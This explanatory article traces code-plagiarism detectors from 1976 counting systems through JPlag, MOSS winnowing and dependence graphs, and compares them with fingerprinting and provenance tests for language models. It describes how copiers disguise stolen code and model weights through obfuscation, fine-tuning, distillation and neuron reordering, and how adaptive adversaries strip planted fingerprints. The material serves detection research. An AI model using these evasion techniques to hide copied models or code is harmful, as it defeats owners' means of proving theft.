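# Model fingerprints and provenance tests in the light of the code plagiarism arms race

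## Copying, disguise and the tests that look for them

Provenance testing means examining a finished program or AI model to find out whether its maker produced it independently or copied it from someone else. Universities have run such tests on student programs since the 1970s. Developers of neural networks, the type of program behind current AI systems, have worked on tests for their models since about 2017. In both settings, a copier may disguise the copy by altering it to hide its origin while keeping it working. A test that reliably catches plain copies can still fail on disguised ones.

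A student in an introductory course might copy a classmate's tic-tac-toe program, rename the variables and move a few lines whose order doesn't affect how the program runs. Sağlam and Schmid report in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) that renaming, reordering and restructuring are all common among students. Renaming does not work against detectors such as MOSS and JPlag, which many universities use. These detectors first turn a program into a sequence of tokens, symbols that stand for elements such as an assignment or the start of a loop, and discard the names. Two programs that differ only in their names therefore give the same sequence. This step is called normalization, which means rewriting both works into a standard form before comparing them, so that a whole class of disguises disappears. Moving lines, however, can change the order of the tokens.

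Language models are copied too. In 2024 a team released Llama3-V, a model derived from another group's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without properly crediting that group. After public scrutiny, the team acknowledged the violation and withdrew the model (Xu, Yue and colleagues, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, 2025). Part of that scrutiny involved questioning the model and inspecting its replies, according to *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025). Models also leak. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu to the sharing site Hugging Face, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal model that an employee of a business partner had leaked.

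### How one model becomes another

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions, with a few simple fixed operations in between. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers by which it multiplies. Training begins with random weights and adjusts them step by step until the outputs fit the training examples. The architecture, meaning the number, size and order of the layers, takes little space to write down, and many models share one. What a model has learned is stored in its weights. Meta's Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, has about seven billion of them. Anyone who has the file of weights can run and alter the model without the developer's help. Some developers publish that file, and others keep it on their own servers and sell only the model's replies.

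A derived model is made by changing the weights of another model. Fine-tuning continues training on additional data, such as conversations that turn a general model into a chat assistant. Pruning removes weights that contribute little. Quantization stores each weight with less precision, for example in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the model smaller and faster. Merging combines the weights of several models, in the simplest version by averaging them. According to the survey *Model Merging* (2026), merging works most easily when the models share an architecture, random starting weights and the first stretch of training.

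In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) measured how much of the original survives these operations. They trained eight small language models from scratch, made derived models from them and computed a similarity score from the weights alone, where 1 means identical and values near 0 mean no common ancestor. For three of the eight, quantized copies averaged 0.999, copies with one further round of training 0.980, and copies that had lost between 30 and 70 percent of their weights 0.937. These models had some 30 million weights, well under a hundredth of the size of Llama 2 7B, and the further training was short. Longer training lowers the score much more. Code Llama, which Meta made from Llama 2 by extensive further training on program code, scored only 0.336 against its parent.

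Distillation copies a model's behavior without copying its weights. A developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In the same experiment, students that started from fresh random weights scored 0.002, no higher than the 0.003 of unrelated models. Comparing weights cannot link such a student to its teacher, so distillation is also a way to evade these tests. OpenAI alleged in September 2026 that its Chinese competitor Moonshot had used distillation on a wide scale, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

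A copier can also disguise a model by changing its weights without changing its behavior. The hidden units in a layer, which each compute one intermediate number, can be in any order. If someone swaps two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights, every output stays the same. A layer with ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and the layers of a large model have thousands of units. Reordering is the counterpart of the student's new variable names, and it can make a naive number-by-number comparison useless. As with the names, whether the disguise works depends on whether the examiner normalizes first.

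None of these operations is suspicious in itself. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, and developers who publish their weights invite this use. Evidence that one model descends from another doesn't show whether its maker had permission. It may not even show which model was copied, because Thakur and Khoury's score is the same in both directions, so the examiner needs release dates or other records to tell parent from child.

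### What an examiner can look at

The most direct evidence of copying is in the weights. An examiner with weight access, also called white-box access, can read the suspect model's parameters and compare them with the original's. A cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a whole file, identifies exact copies. The hash changes if even one weight does, so to detect derived models, examiners have to compare the weights for similarity instead.

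Often the suspect model runs on somebody else's server and the examiner can only send it inputs and read the replies, which is called query access or black-box access. The owner may ask questions to which only their own model gives a certain odd answer, or may compare the general pattern of replies. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the general pattern to test whether a suspect model is a light customization of a known one. It relies on the observation that a fine-tuned model's replies usually stay closer to its parent's than to those of unrelated models, and reports fairly accurate results on openly available models. Some services give partial access, which falls between query access and full access to the model, for instance by also returning the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible next word.

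Query access is easier to get than access to the weights, but it gives weaker evidence. Weights are fixed numbers, whereas a model usually picks its words with some randomness and can give different replies to the same question. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) attributes a significant performance gap between the two approaches to this difference. Yet the owner of a stolen model seldom has the thief's weights. *Membership is Ownership* (2026), a proposal for models that generate images, deals with this by assuming a third-party verifier, such as a court, that can read both models and has a set of public reference models for comparison. That assumption suits a lawsuit but not the earlier stage, when the owner has only a suspicion and a web address.

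The remaining source of evidence is text that a model has written. A developer can watermark this text with a hidden signal, typically by using a secret key to bias the choice of words. Anyone with the key can then look for the pattern in a document without access to any model. Such a signal identifies text better than it identifies models. Xu and colleagues explain that in most designs the software that picks each word adds the bias, outside the weights, so a copier who runs the weights with different software produces text without the watermark. A watermark stays with the copied weights only if training has put it into them.

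The word "fingerprint" means different things in code plagiarism detection and in research on models. A program fingerprint is the small set of hash values that a plagiarism detector uses to represent a program for quick comparison, and every program has one. A model fingerprint is a trait, planted or natural, that lets a model's owner recognize the model or its descendants. Researchers who work on models also disagree about the term. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reserves "fingerprint" for natural traits and counts everything planted as a watermark, while Xu and colleagues use "model fingerprint" for both. Training a model to give a fixed reply to a secret question is called both "instructional fingerprinting" and "backdoor watermarking" in the literature.

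### What the copier knows and wants

Security researchers judge a test by the opponent it can withstand, so they state in advance what that opponent can do. Nasery and colleagues give the most demanding recent description for language models. Their adversary has the complete weights and sells access to the model. The adversary also knows the published detection method, can run it privately, and can try out any change to the weights offline. It lacks only the owner's random choices, such as which secret questions the owner picked. The copy must still give useful replies. Nasery and colleagues measure an attack's success by the share of the owner's questions that no longer confirm ownership. They weigh this against the copy's remaining accuracy on four benchmarks, which cover instruction following, school mathematics, graduate-level science and trivia, so an attack that erases every trace but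 ruins the model counts for little.

They also assume that the adversary has no other model of equal quality. An adversary who had one could use it to reword every reply, but would then have had little reason to steal. Plagiarism detectors have no secret keys, and students can read how they work, so teachers relied instead on a similar assumption, that hiding a copy takes more effort than doing the work oneself.

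*Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) assumes a weaker adversary, who may suspect that the model carries a planted question and reply but knows nothing of their form. This adversary can fine-tune, prune or quantize the model and can block inputs that look statistically unusual. Honest users also fine-tune and quantize models every day, so Liu and colleagues separate such ordinary changes from deliberate attempts to remove or forge a signal. Surviving ordinary fine-tuning does not show that a test can withstand an adaptive attack, which is a disguise designed by someone who knows how the detector works.

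### Error rates, and why innocent pairs dominate

Most of these tests return a score, and the examiner chooses a threshold above which a pair counts as a suspected copy. The true positive rate is the share of real copies that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of independent works that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a true positive rate means very little without the matching false positive rate.

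Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare tests without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen independent work, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Thakur and Khoury reached 1.0 on their small language models, where each of the 21 related pairs scored higher than all 24 unrelated pairs. This is a good result, but the sample is small. Zero false alarms in 24 unrelated pairs is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a false positive rate of almost 12 percent. The true uncertainty is larger because some of these pairs share models.

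A rate of that size would be unworkable in a classroom, because the detector compares every program with every other. A class of *n* students yields *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 1,225 for 50 students. For one tic-tac-toe assignment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Sağlam and Schmid analyzed 188,805 pairs of unrelated programs, the number of pairs that 615 programs form. Even a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would flag about 189 of those pairs.

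Suppose the same class also contained 20 copied pairs and the detector found 18 of them. The teacher would then have a list of 207 pairs, more than nine in ten of them innocent. Each student is compared with 614 others, so if the errors were independent, a student who had copied nothing would have a 46 percent chance of appearing on the list. To expect fewer than one false alarm in the whole class, the teacher would need a false alarm rate below 1 in 188,805.

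No fixed similarity threshold works across assignments. In Sağlam and Schmid's data, the median similarity between unrelated programs was about 0 percent on a task about networks and about 16 percent on a large board game, where everyone had to build similar parts. A cutoff that suits one assignment can raise many false alarms on another or miss copies there. So detectors give teachers a ranked list, and a person reads the top of it and decides which programs were copied.

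An owner with one suspect model has the opposite problem. With only one pair to check, false alarms do not accumulate, but there are very few unrelated models to show how high a score can get by chance. Thakur and Khoury set their threshold at the highest score of any independently trained reference model. With *n* reference models, an unrelated suspect exceeds that threshold with a probability of at most 1/(*n* + 1), provided that it is comparable to the references. For Llama 2 they had seven independent models of the same architecture, which guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 1 in 8. A mistake seems far less likely than that, since none of the seven scored above 0.0004 and the lowest-scoring descendant reached 0.336. But a guarantee of 1 in 1,000 would take 999 independently trained models, and fine-tuned versions of the same parent are not independent.

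## 1976 to 2003: from counting symbols to matching runs of code

The earliest detectors reduced each student program to a few counts. Karl Ottenstein of Purdue University described one for Fortran programs in April 1976, in *An Algorithmic Approach to the Detection and Prevention of Plagiarism*. It is the oldest system that Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen could trace in *JPlag* (2000), a report on their own detector. Ottenstein's system used four measures devised by the computer scientist Maurice Halstead: the number of different operators (symbols that do something, such as a plus sign), the number of different operands (the names and numbers that operators act on), and the total number of each. It treated two programs as copies only if all four numbers agreed.

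The line `total = total + price * quantity` has three different operators, three different operands, three operators in all and four operands in all. These counts stay the same if a copier renames the variables or moves the line elsewhere in the program, two very common disguises. But if the copier first stores the product in a new variable and adds it on the next line, the result is the same and the counts change from 3, 3, 3 and 4 to 3, 4, 4 and 6. Since the system required exact agreement, one such edit anywhere in a program could hide the copy. Different code can also have matching counts. For example, `balance = balance * rate - fee` does different arithmetic but has the same four counts as the original line. In a short exercise, where everybody writes about the same amount of code, such coincidences can extend to whole programs.

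Designers in the 1980s tried to fix this by using more measures, up to 24, and by accepting near matches. Their systems treated each program as a point in a space with one dimension per measure and reported programs whose points lay close together. Accepting near matches catches lightly edited copies, but it also flags students who happened to write a similar number of loops and assignments. Prechelt and colleagues argue that adding measures cannot remove this fault, because totals for a whole program don't show where in the program each item occurred.

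Geoff Whale's *Identification of Program Similarity in Large Populations* (1990) introduced measures of detector performance and found the counting systems inadequate by them. Verco and Wise's *Plagiarism à la Mode* (1996) compared two counting systems with three that used program structure, and the structural ones always did as well or better. Whale and Wise had each built a structural detector, so neither was a neutral judge.

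### From counts to tokens

Structural detectors turn each program into tokens, keeping their order and discarding only what a copier can easily change. They then look for runs of tokens that two programs share.

Michael Wise of the University of Sydney built one of these detectors, YAP, and described its third version in *YAP3* (1996). The program deletes comments and text strings, changes capitals to lower case, and maps near-synonyms in the programming language to one word. It then drops every word that does not belong to the language, including any names the student invented. YAP also sorts functions into the order in which the student's program calls them and writes out each function's full tokens at its first call, so shuffling the functions in the file does not hide copying. The drawback, Wise noted, is that moving a single call also moves a long stretch of tokens.

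Whale's detector, Plague, fully analyzes a program's grammar. Verco and Wise found YAP just as effective without any such analysis, and omitting this step makes it much easier to add support for another programming language.

The harder part was comparing the token sequences, and Wise went through three methods. The first YAP looked for the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both programs, with gaps allowed. This method handles extra tokens well but moved blocks badly. If a copier swaps the two halves of a program, the match can cover one half and little of the other. Wise had seen that students were good at shuffling independent pieces of code. In his example, changing only the order of the branches in one statement lowered YAP's score for the copy to 73 percent.

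YAP2, released in late 1992, used an algorithm that pairs elements occurring only once in each file and extends each match outward. The algorithm can match blocks that have been moved, but programs contain few unique elements, since the four most common tokens can make up more than half of a program. Wise grouped the tokens in overlapping threes, which only partly helped. Adding a few print statements could break a long match, and the rest of the matching code often had no unique element from which to start another match, so the score fell steeply.

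### Greedy string tiling

Wise's third method, greedy string tiling, became the core of YAP3 and of JPlag, a web service at the University of Karlsruhe. *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag* (Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen, 2002) shows how a ten-line Java program that counts characters turns into twelve tokens. The line `int count = 0;` becomes two tokens, one for a variable definition and one for an assignment. The line `count++` becomes another assignment token, and reading a character and printing the result each become a method call token. JPlag ignores layout, comments, names and the values of constants, and by default it also ignores the arithmetic inside expressions. But it parses Java fully, so it can record "beginning of a method" where a simpler tool would record an opening brace, and this makes accidental matches rarer.

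The comparison of two programs then runs as follows:

1. Find the longest run of tokens that occurs in both programs, using only tokens that no earlier match has taken.
2. Mark this run in both programs as a tile. If several runs tie for longest and do not overlap, mark them all.
3. Repeat with the unmarked tokens until no run of the minimum match length *M* is left. JPlag uses *M* = 9.

The similarity of programs A and B is twice the number of tokens in tiles, divided by the combined length of the two programs. If the programs have 100 and 120 tokens and share tiles of 40, 25 and 12, the tiles cover 77 tokens and the similarity is 2 × 77 / 220, or 70 percent. A tile's position doesn't affect the score, so moving a large function to the other end of the file doesn't hide copying. The method is "greedy" because it always takes the longest run available, although several shorter tiles might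 sometimes cover more tokens. Wise defended this choice by arguing that long runs are less likely to match by accident. When he wrote, nobody had a fast method that guaranteed the best possible cover.

The minimum length matters because short runs of tokens often match by chance. In the Java programs that Prechelt and colleagues analysed for their 2000 report, method calls, assignments and variable definitions made up 58 percent of all tokens. With those frequencies, two tokens picked at random are the same about one time in eight. Two unrelated programs of 300 tokens each would then share a run of three tokens, YAP3's default minimum, at about 170 pairs of positions. For runs of nine, the expected number is below 0.001. Real code repeats stock phrases, so accidental matches are more common than this calculation suggests, but they are still far rarer for runs of nine than for runs of three.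 Prechelt and colleagues tried minimum lengths from 3 to 40 and found that 7 to 11 worked best. Shorter minimums produced matches between independently written programs, and longer ones missed copied passages.

The minimum match length is also JPlag's weak point. Inserting one token in the middle of a shared run of sixteen leaves two runs of eight, and JPlag counts neither. Prechelt and colleagues call such a break a "local confusion". To escape detection, a plagiarist has to cause these breaks throughout the program.

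Checking every token in one program against every token in another would be slow for long programs. JPlag therefore computes a hash for each run of nine tokens and compares only runs whose hashes match. In 2002 it took about six seconds to read 99 programs of roughly 250 lines each and compare all 4,851 pairs.

### Winnowing

MOSS, short for Measure Of Software Similarity, is a free internet service that the computer scientist Alex Aiken has run since 1997. *Winnowing*, a 2003 paper by Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, was the first to describe how it works. To search large collections without comparing every pair of documents in full, the method stores a small fingerprint of each document in an index, much as a search engine stores words.

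The method first cuts the normalized program into *k*-grams, the overlapping runs of *k* consecutive symbols, and computes a hash value for each one. There are almost as many *k*-grams as symbols, so an index of all the values would be larger than the documents. The detector has to keep only some of the values, and it must keep the same ones in the original and in the copy. Keeping every tenth value fails because one symbol added at the start shifts all the positions. An earlier rule kept the values divisible by a fixed number *p*. This does not depend on position, but it can leave long gaps. When Schleimer and colleagues applied the rule with *p* = 50 to half a million web pages, it kept no values from one stretch of more than 29,900 characters.

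Winnowing closes the gaps. The user chooses a noise threshold *k* and a guarantee threshold *t*. The method reports no match shorter than *k* and finds every match of length *t* or more. The program slides a window of *w* = *t* − *k* + 1 hash values along the sequence and keeps the smallest value in the window at each position, or the rightmost of them if there is a tie. It records a value only once when several neighboring windows select it.

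*Mossad* (Devore-McDonald and Berger, 2020) gives a small example with *k* = 3 and *t* = 5. Two lines of C, `int hello = 0;` and `return hello;`, give eight tokens: type, name, equals sign, number, semicolon, return, name, semicolon. These form six overlapping groups of three, which have the hash values 30, 15, 56, 83, 71 and 10 in the example. The window size is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3.

| Window | Smallest value | What happens |
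|---|---|---|
| 30, 15, 56 | 15 | recorded |
| 15, 56, 83 | 15 | same value in the same place, already recorded |
| 56, 83, 71 | 56 | recorded |
| 83, 71, 10 | 10 | recorded |

The program fingerprint is 15, 56 and 10.

The guarantee follows from the window size. A run of *t* tokens contains *t* − *k* + 1 groups of *k*, which is exactly one full window. If two programs share such a run, the same window of hash values occurs in both, and both keep the same value because the choice depends only on what is in the window. In the example, any other program that contains the first five tokens will also keep 15. Shared runs shorter than *t* but at least *k* tokens long may or may not be detected. If another program shared only the four tokens from the number to the second name, it would have the values 83 and 71 in common with this one. Neither is in the fingerprint, so MOSS would miss the match.

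Schleimer and colleagues also calculated what share of the values the method has to store. Two neighboring windows cover *w* + 1 values, and the second window adds a new fingerprint only if the smallest of these values is the first, which the second window no longer covers, or the last, which it has just gained. For random values, each position is equally likely to hold the smallest, so the method keeps 2/(*w* + 1) of the values, or half in the small example. Any method that chooses only by the contents of the window must keep at least 1.5/(*w* + 1). If the divisibility rule is set to keep the same share as winnowing with a large window, it leaves a given stretch of the guaranteed length without any fingerprint about 13.5 percent of the time.

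MOSS first removes white space and comments and replaces every name with the same symbol. Schleimer and colleagues had also tried checking whether the names in one program could be consistently renamed into those of the other, but replacing all names with one symbol and raising *k* by one worked just as well. Teachers can submit the code they handed out, and MOSS then discards any match with it, so that innocent students don't look alike just because they all started from the same material.

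The value of *k* has a similar effect. For each type of document, Schleimer and colleagues found a length at which reported matches were probably copies, while a slightly smaller one produced many obvious false positives. They based this on their own inspection of results, without a formal experiment. They also said that users had never reported a false positive, but by that they meant a hash collision, where two different runs happen to get the same value. If two students independently write the same run of tokens, the match is correct but could wrongly suggest copying.

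### Sixty-five deliberate copies

Prechelt and colleagues tested JPlag on four sets of real student programs in which they had identified the copies by hand, flagging any pair more than 50 percent similar. For three of the sets, JPlag found all six copied pairs and flagged no innocent ones. Programs for the fourth exercise, multiplying permutations, averaged only 43 lines, which left little room for variety. The researchers had identified six suspected pairs in this set, though they doubted that these were real plagiarism. JPlag found four of them and also flagged seven of the 1,764 other pairs, so most of the pairs it flagged were innocent. A cutoff of 39 percent would have caught all six along with 28 innocent pairs, while a cutoff of 68 percent would have caught only one and flagged no innocent pairs.

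Twelve copied pairs were too few to study disguise, so the researchers put out a public call for plagiarisms. Volunteers picked one of twelve student programs and altered it the way a student would to fool a detector without spending much time. Most took between 7 and 40 minutes. The researchers received 65 copies and recorded the changes in these and in the copies students had made themselves. The table shows how many programs had each kind of change, and in how many it broke at least one match.

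| Kind of change | Programs | Broke a match |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 48 | 0 |
| Names | 44 | 0 |
| Text or format of the output | 33 | 2 |
| Comments | 30 | 0 |
| Declaration lists, access modifiers, constants | 15 | 0 |
| Order of variable and method declarations | 55 | 9 |
| Form of loops and branches | 35 | 35 |
| Temporary variables and subexpressions | 28 | 28 |
| Splitting or merging methods | 20 | 16 |
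| Redundant code | 15 | 14 |
| Scope of variables | 9 | 9 |
| Order of independent statements | 8 | 6 |
| Data structures | 6 | 5 |
| Equivalent arithmetic or library calls | 5 | 2 |
| Deliberate bugs | 5 | 3 |
| Redesign of the code | 3 | 3 |

Because of normalization, the changes in the first five rows hardly ever affect the tokens. Reordering declarations broke a match only where the moved pieces were shorter than nine tokens. The remaining changes alter the tokens, and they broke a match about nine times in ten.

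Breaking one match is usually not enough to escape detection. In the scores Prechelt and colleagues published for every copy, 61 of the 65 scored above 50 percent against their originals. Fifteen scored 100 percent, although at most four of those had been left unedited. Of the four that escaped, three were versions of the 43-line exercise, where a few edits are enough to touch most runs of nine tokens. The fourth, a version of a 263-line game, scored only 13 percent.

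JPlag's detection rate is lower when all pairs are counted, including two copies of the same original, because each copier had changed different places. On this count, it found 92 percent of the pairs for the game and 73 percent for the short exercise. The one well-disguised game accounts for 14 missed pairs, one with its original and 13 with the other copies of that original.

In Prechelt and colleagues' tests on the same material, MOSS did as well as their own tool on the longer programs. On the students' own permutation programs, it found at most two of the six suspected pairs, even with the cutoff at 10 percent. They could not explain the difference because the description of winnowing had not yet been published. They were comparing their own tool with a rival on only a handful of programs, and Devore-McDonald and Berger later found MOSS the most effective of the detectors they tried.

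Prechelt and colleagues concluded that disguising copied code successfully either takes a lot of work or makes the code look ridiculous to a human reader. Their experiment supports this for people who edit by hand in less than an hour, though one volunteer evaded detection just by adding redundant code. Doing this throughout a program is tedious by hand, but in 2020 Devore-McDonald and Berger automated the insertion of statements that do nothing.

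## 1999 to 2019: automatic disguise, dependence graphs and software birthmarks

An obfuscator rewrites a program to make it hard for people to understand without changing what it does. Such tools existed well before 2020 because software companies wanted to protect their products from pirates, but a student can use the same tool to disguise a classmate's homework.

Collberg, Myles and Stepp (2004) tested MOSS on disguised code in *Cheating Cheating Detectors*. They took a Java class of about 40 lines, which stores a set of objects, and transformed it in eight ways, mostly with a research obfuscator called SandMark. MOSS then compared each version with the original. The version in which only names had changed, for example from `removeElement` to `elementRemove`, scored 98 percent. MOSS found no similarity in the other seven, whose changes included merging methods and swapping the two branches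 of every `if` statement.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about the individual transformations. SandMark works on compiled Java, so for most versions the researchers had to compile the class and turn the result back into source code with a decompiler. One of the eight tests used only this round trip, and it removed every match, because the decompiler had rewritten `for` loops as `while` loops and rearranged the conditions. Another version, in which names became short and meaningless, also scored zero. MOSS ignores names, so the decompiler was probably responsible there too. These results don't show whether swapping the branches would have worked by itself.

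Many of the seven versions still contained long stretches that a person would recognize at a glance. But Collberg and colleagues warned that a student could check a disguised copy with MOSS before handing it in.

### Eight changes to 69 programs

In 2017 Ko, Choi and Kim, researchers in South Korea, ran a larger test on real coursework. Their paper, *COAT*, describes a tool that makes eight kinds of behavior-preserving change directly in C source code, without a decompiler. They applied it to 69 student programs from three assignments and scored each copy against its original with the detectors MOSS, JPlag, SIM and Sherlock. The table gives the mean scores, out of 100, for the largest assignment, which had 31 programs.

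| Change | MOSS | JPlag | SIM | Sherlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of function parameters | 88 | 100 | 93 | 63 |
| Form of loop conditions | 95 | 100 | 98 | 80 |
| Grouping of variable declarations | 96 | 95 | 97 | 81 |
| Nesting of data structures | 72 | 70 | 86 | 84 |
| Array values written as arithmetic | 71 | 100 | 81 | 71 |
| Statements that do nothing | 71 | 45 | 87 | 63 |
| Printing of empty text | 94 | 100 | 97 | 83 |
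| White space and comments | 99 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| All eight together | 4 | 10 | 9 | 4 |

Apart from changes to white space, which Sherlock does not remove, no single change brought a score below 45. All eight together cut the mean scores for the three assignments to between 4 and 16.2. The minimum match length probably explains much of this drop. One change usually leaves pieces of a shared run long enough to count, but several close together leave pieces that are too short.

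Low scores for copies would matter less if independent programs scored even lower, so Ko and colleagues mixed the copies with an equal number of independent pairs and tried cutoffs from 0 to 50. Guessing would be right half the time on this mix. At their best cutoffs, MOSS classified 56 percent of the pairs correctly and JPlag 77 percent.

The copies were about one and a half times as long as the originals and ran almost as fast, but everyone in a small pilot study spotted them easily. Devore-McDonald and Berger later found much the same with general-purpose obfuscators. The best one still left about a quarter of the MOSS scores between 40 and 98 percent, and its output was obviously disguised. Automation had removed the tedium that Prechelt and colleagues had counted on, but the copies still looked odd. Looking odd gives a copy away only if somebody reads it, and many teachers read only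 the pairs that a detector ranks highly.

Ko and colleagues also compared compiled versions of the programs using a tool called BinDiff, and every copy scored above 0.8 out of 1 against its original. Compiling is a form of normalization, since a compiler can translate differently written source code into similar machine instructions. But Ko and colleagues reported no scores for independent programs, so the result does not show how many false positives this comparison would produce.

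### Comparing dependencies

A more thorough normalization had been available since 2006. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *GPLAG*, represent each function of a program by its program dependence graph, a structure that Karl Ottenstein, who built the 1976 detector, had helped to introduce for compilers in 1987. Each vertex of the graph is a statement, labelled with a type such as assignment, call or declaration. The edges record which statements depend on which others, and there are two kinds:

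- A data edge runs from statement A to statement B if A may set a variable that B may use, and the program can get from A to B without setting that variable again on the way.
- A control edge runs from a condition to each statement that runs or doesn't run depending on that condition.

In a program with the lines `tax = price * rate;`, `print(title);` and `total = price + tax;`, the third line needs the result of the first, so a data edge joins them in the dependence graph. The print statement is connected to neither, so a copier can move it to the top or bottom, which changes the order of the tokens but not the graph.

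Liu and colleagues considered five disguises. Three of them, changing the layout, renaming variables and reordering independent statements, do not affect the graph. Replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop leaves it the same or adds a vertex. Inserting code adds vertices and edges, but the original graph remains inside the larger one if the program still works. GPLAG therefore looks for the original function's graph within the suspect's, a problem called subgraph isomorphism. Because a copier might find other tricks, such as merging two loop counters into one variable, it accepts a match that covers 90 percent of the original vertices. The researchers argued that changing more than a tenth of a graph without causing errors is almost as much work as rewriting the code, but they did not test this.

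The GPLAG researchers disguised `join`, a 667-line Unix program, in two hours with about a hundred edits, after which neither MOSS nor JPlag recognized it. Writing an equally mature program would take far longer, so this case already contradicted the belief that hiding a copy takes more work than writing the program oneself, even when the disguise is made by hand. GPLAG found all six functions that were large enough to compare, in under 0.1 seconds, not counting the time to build the dependence graphs. The researchers had used only disguises that GPLAG was designed to withstand, so they didn't test it against an adaptive attack.

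Matching can be slow because subgraph isomorphism is NP-complete. No known method solves every case quickly, and some pairs of functions can take hours. GPLAG stops any comparison that reaches 100 seconds and counts the pair as unmatched. It also omits control edges to save time. Comparing the 107 larger functions of `less`, a text viewer, with an exact copy still took 1,171 seconds. A filter reduced this to about 7 seconds by skipping pairs whose graphs have very different proportions of each vertex type. Like the detectors of the 1970s, the filter relies on counts, and a copier could change the proportions by inserting a lot of code. Even with the filter, GPLAG reported 114 matches, so at least seven paired different functions.

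The researchers also placed the six functions and their disguised versions inside different large programs. With the filter, GPLAG found all six every time, along with one to three false matches. A lawyer comparing two products can check three false matches by hand. Comparing the programs of a class as large as the one at Karlsruhe would take more than two days if one pair in a hundred reached a single 100-second limit. GPLAG also ignores functions whose graphs have ten vertices or fewer, which excluded 530 of the 782 functions in its four test programs, so it might have very little to compare in a 43-line exercise.

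Liu and colleagues were concerned with companies that take the core of an open-source project, and thought existing detectors were good enough for classes. Teachers who wanted a graph-based detector could hardly have found one. Cheers, Lin and Smith (2021), in *Evaluating the robustness of source code plagiarism detection tools to pervasive plagiarism-hiding modifications*, found only six plagiarism detectors available for reuse, none of them graph-based, and several researchers told Devore-McDonald and Berger that their detectors were not available.

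Cheers and colleagues wrote a simple graph-based tool and tested it alongside ten other detectors on automatically disguised copies of 575 student programs. Five of the 14 kinds of change, including reordering statements and replacing `for` loops, clearly lowered the scores of token-based tools. The graph-based tool withstood these five best, but it was vulnerable to changes of wording that token-based tools filter out. Graphs were also less necessary in ordinary cases than the experiments with heavy disguise suggest. When the researchers altered at most 40 percent of the places where a change was possible, almost all the detectors that did not compare raw text still gave suspicious scores. In 2024, *Detecting Automatic Software Plagiarism via Token Sequence Normalization* brought dependence graphs back to classroom plagiarism detection as a defense against automatic disguise.

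### Birthmarks in compiled programs

Companies usually sell software without its source code, so the owner of a stolen program can often examine only the compiled form of the suspect product. The owner can look for a software birthmark, which is a trait that the program already has and its copies share, or a software watermark, which is a signal that the developer planted. Natural and planted model fingerprints differ in the same way.

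In *k-gram Based Software Birthmarks*, Myles and Collberg (2005) define a birthmark as a characteristic that can be extracted from the program alone and that a copy shares with its original. Their own birthmark uses opcodes, the names of the basic instructions in a compiled program, without the data they act on. It collects the runs of *k* consecutive opcodes in each method and combines them into one set for the whole program. The set doesn't record the order or frequency of the runs, so moving a method or duplicating a block of code has little effect.

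Suppose a method has the opcodes load, load, add, store, load, return. With *k* = 3 this gives four runs. If a copier inserts two harmless instructions, push and pop, after the store, two of the four runs survive and the similarity is 50 percent. The formula divides the number of shared runs by the number in the original, so the score stays at 50 percent even if the copier puts the method in a much larger program. Dividing by all runs found in either program would give only 25 percent here, and the score would fall further as more code was added.

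To measure resilience, Myles and Collberg ran three obfuscators on Conzilla, a Java program with 3,092 methods. They compared their birthmark with a combination of four others from *Java Birthmarks* (Tamada et al., 2005), which are based on features such as the sequence of method calls and class inheritance. The table shows the percentage similarity between the original and each disguised copy for *k* = 5.

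| Disguise | *k*-gram birthmark | Tamada et al., combined |
|---|---|---|
| SandMark: instruction order and branches | 84 | 49 |
| SandMark: split classes, added code and fields, changed data types | 65 | 1 |
| Codeshield | 100 | 5 |
| Smokescreen | 74 | 7 |

As with JPlag's minimum match length, raising *k* lowers the scores of both innocent pairs and disguised copies. Myles and Collberg chose 4 or 5 after comparing 222 Java programs from the internet in 111 pairs. At *k* = 5, 106 of the pairs scored 40 percent or less. The other five were one pair of identical programs and four pairs of versions of the same program.

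All four disguised copies therefore scored well above every unrelated pair. But the copies came from a single program, and nobody had designed the obfuscators to defeat this birthmark. The unrelated programs mostly did different jobs, which makes them easier to tell apart than two competing products. Myles and Collberg did not know whether the method would work on student assignments, where everyone solves the same problem. Other birthmarks fared badly. Myles and Collberg's 2004 paper, *Detecting Software Theft via Whole Program Path Birthmarks*, had used the path a program takes while it runs as a birthmark, which existing obfuscators could defeat by 2007.

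### Watermarks and an impossibility proof

A watermark can carry information that a birthmark cannot, such as the buyer's customer number. Collberg and colleagues suggested in their 2004 paper that embedding a student's identification number in the homework might show who wrote the original. It is hard to make such a mark last. In *Dynamic Graph-Based Software Fingerprinting*, Collberg, Thomborson and Townsend require that the owner can still find the mark reliably after someone has translated, optimized or obfuscated the program.

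Barak and colleagues (2012), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper first published in 2001, asked whether any scheme could do this for all programs. Their definition has two algorithms with a shared secret key, one that plants a message and one that reads it. The main requirements are these:

1. The marked program computes exactly the same function as the original.
2. The reader always recovers the message from a marked program and, for a randomly chosen key, almost never finds one in a program without a mark.
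3. Having the marked program gives a copier almost no advantage. An efficient attacker who has it must be no more likely, apart from a negligible margin, to produce an equivalent program without the message than some efficient algorithm with only query access is to produce any equivalent program.

The third requirement takes very simple functions into account. Anyone who can work out a function completely from its outputs can write a new program for it, and no watermark could prevent that.

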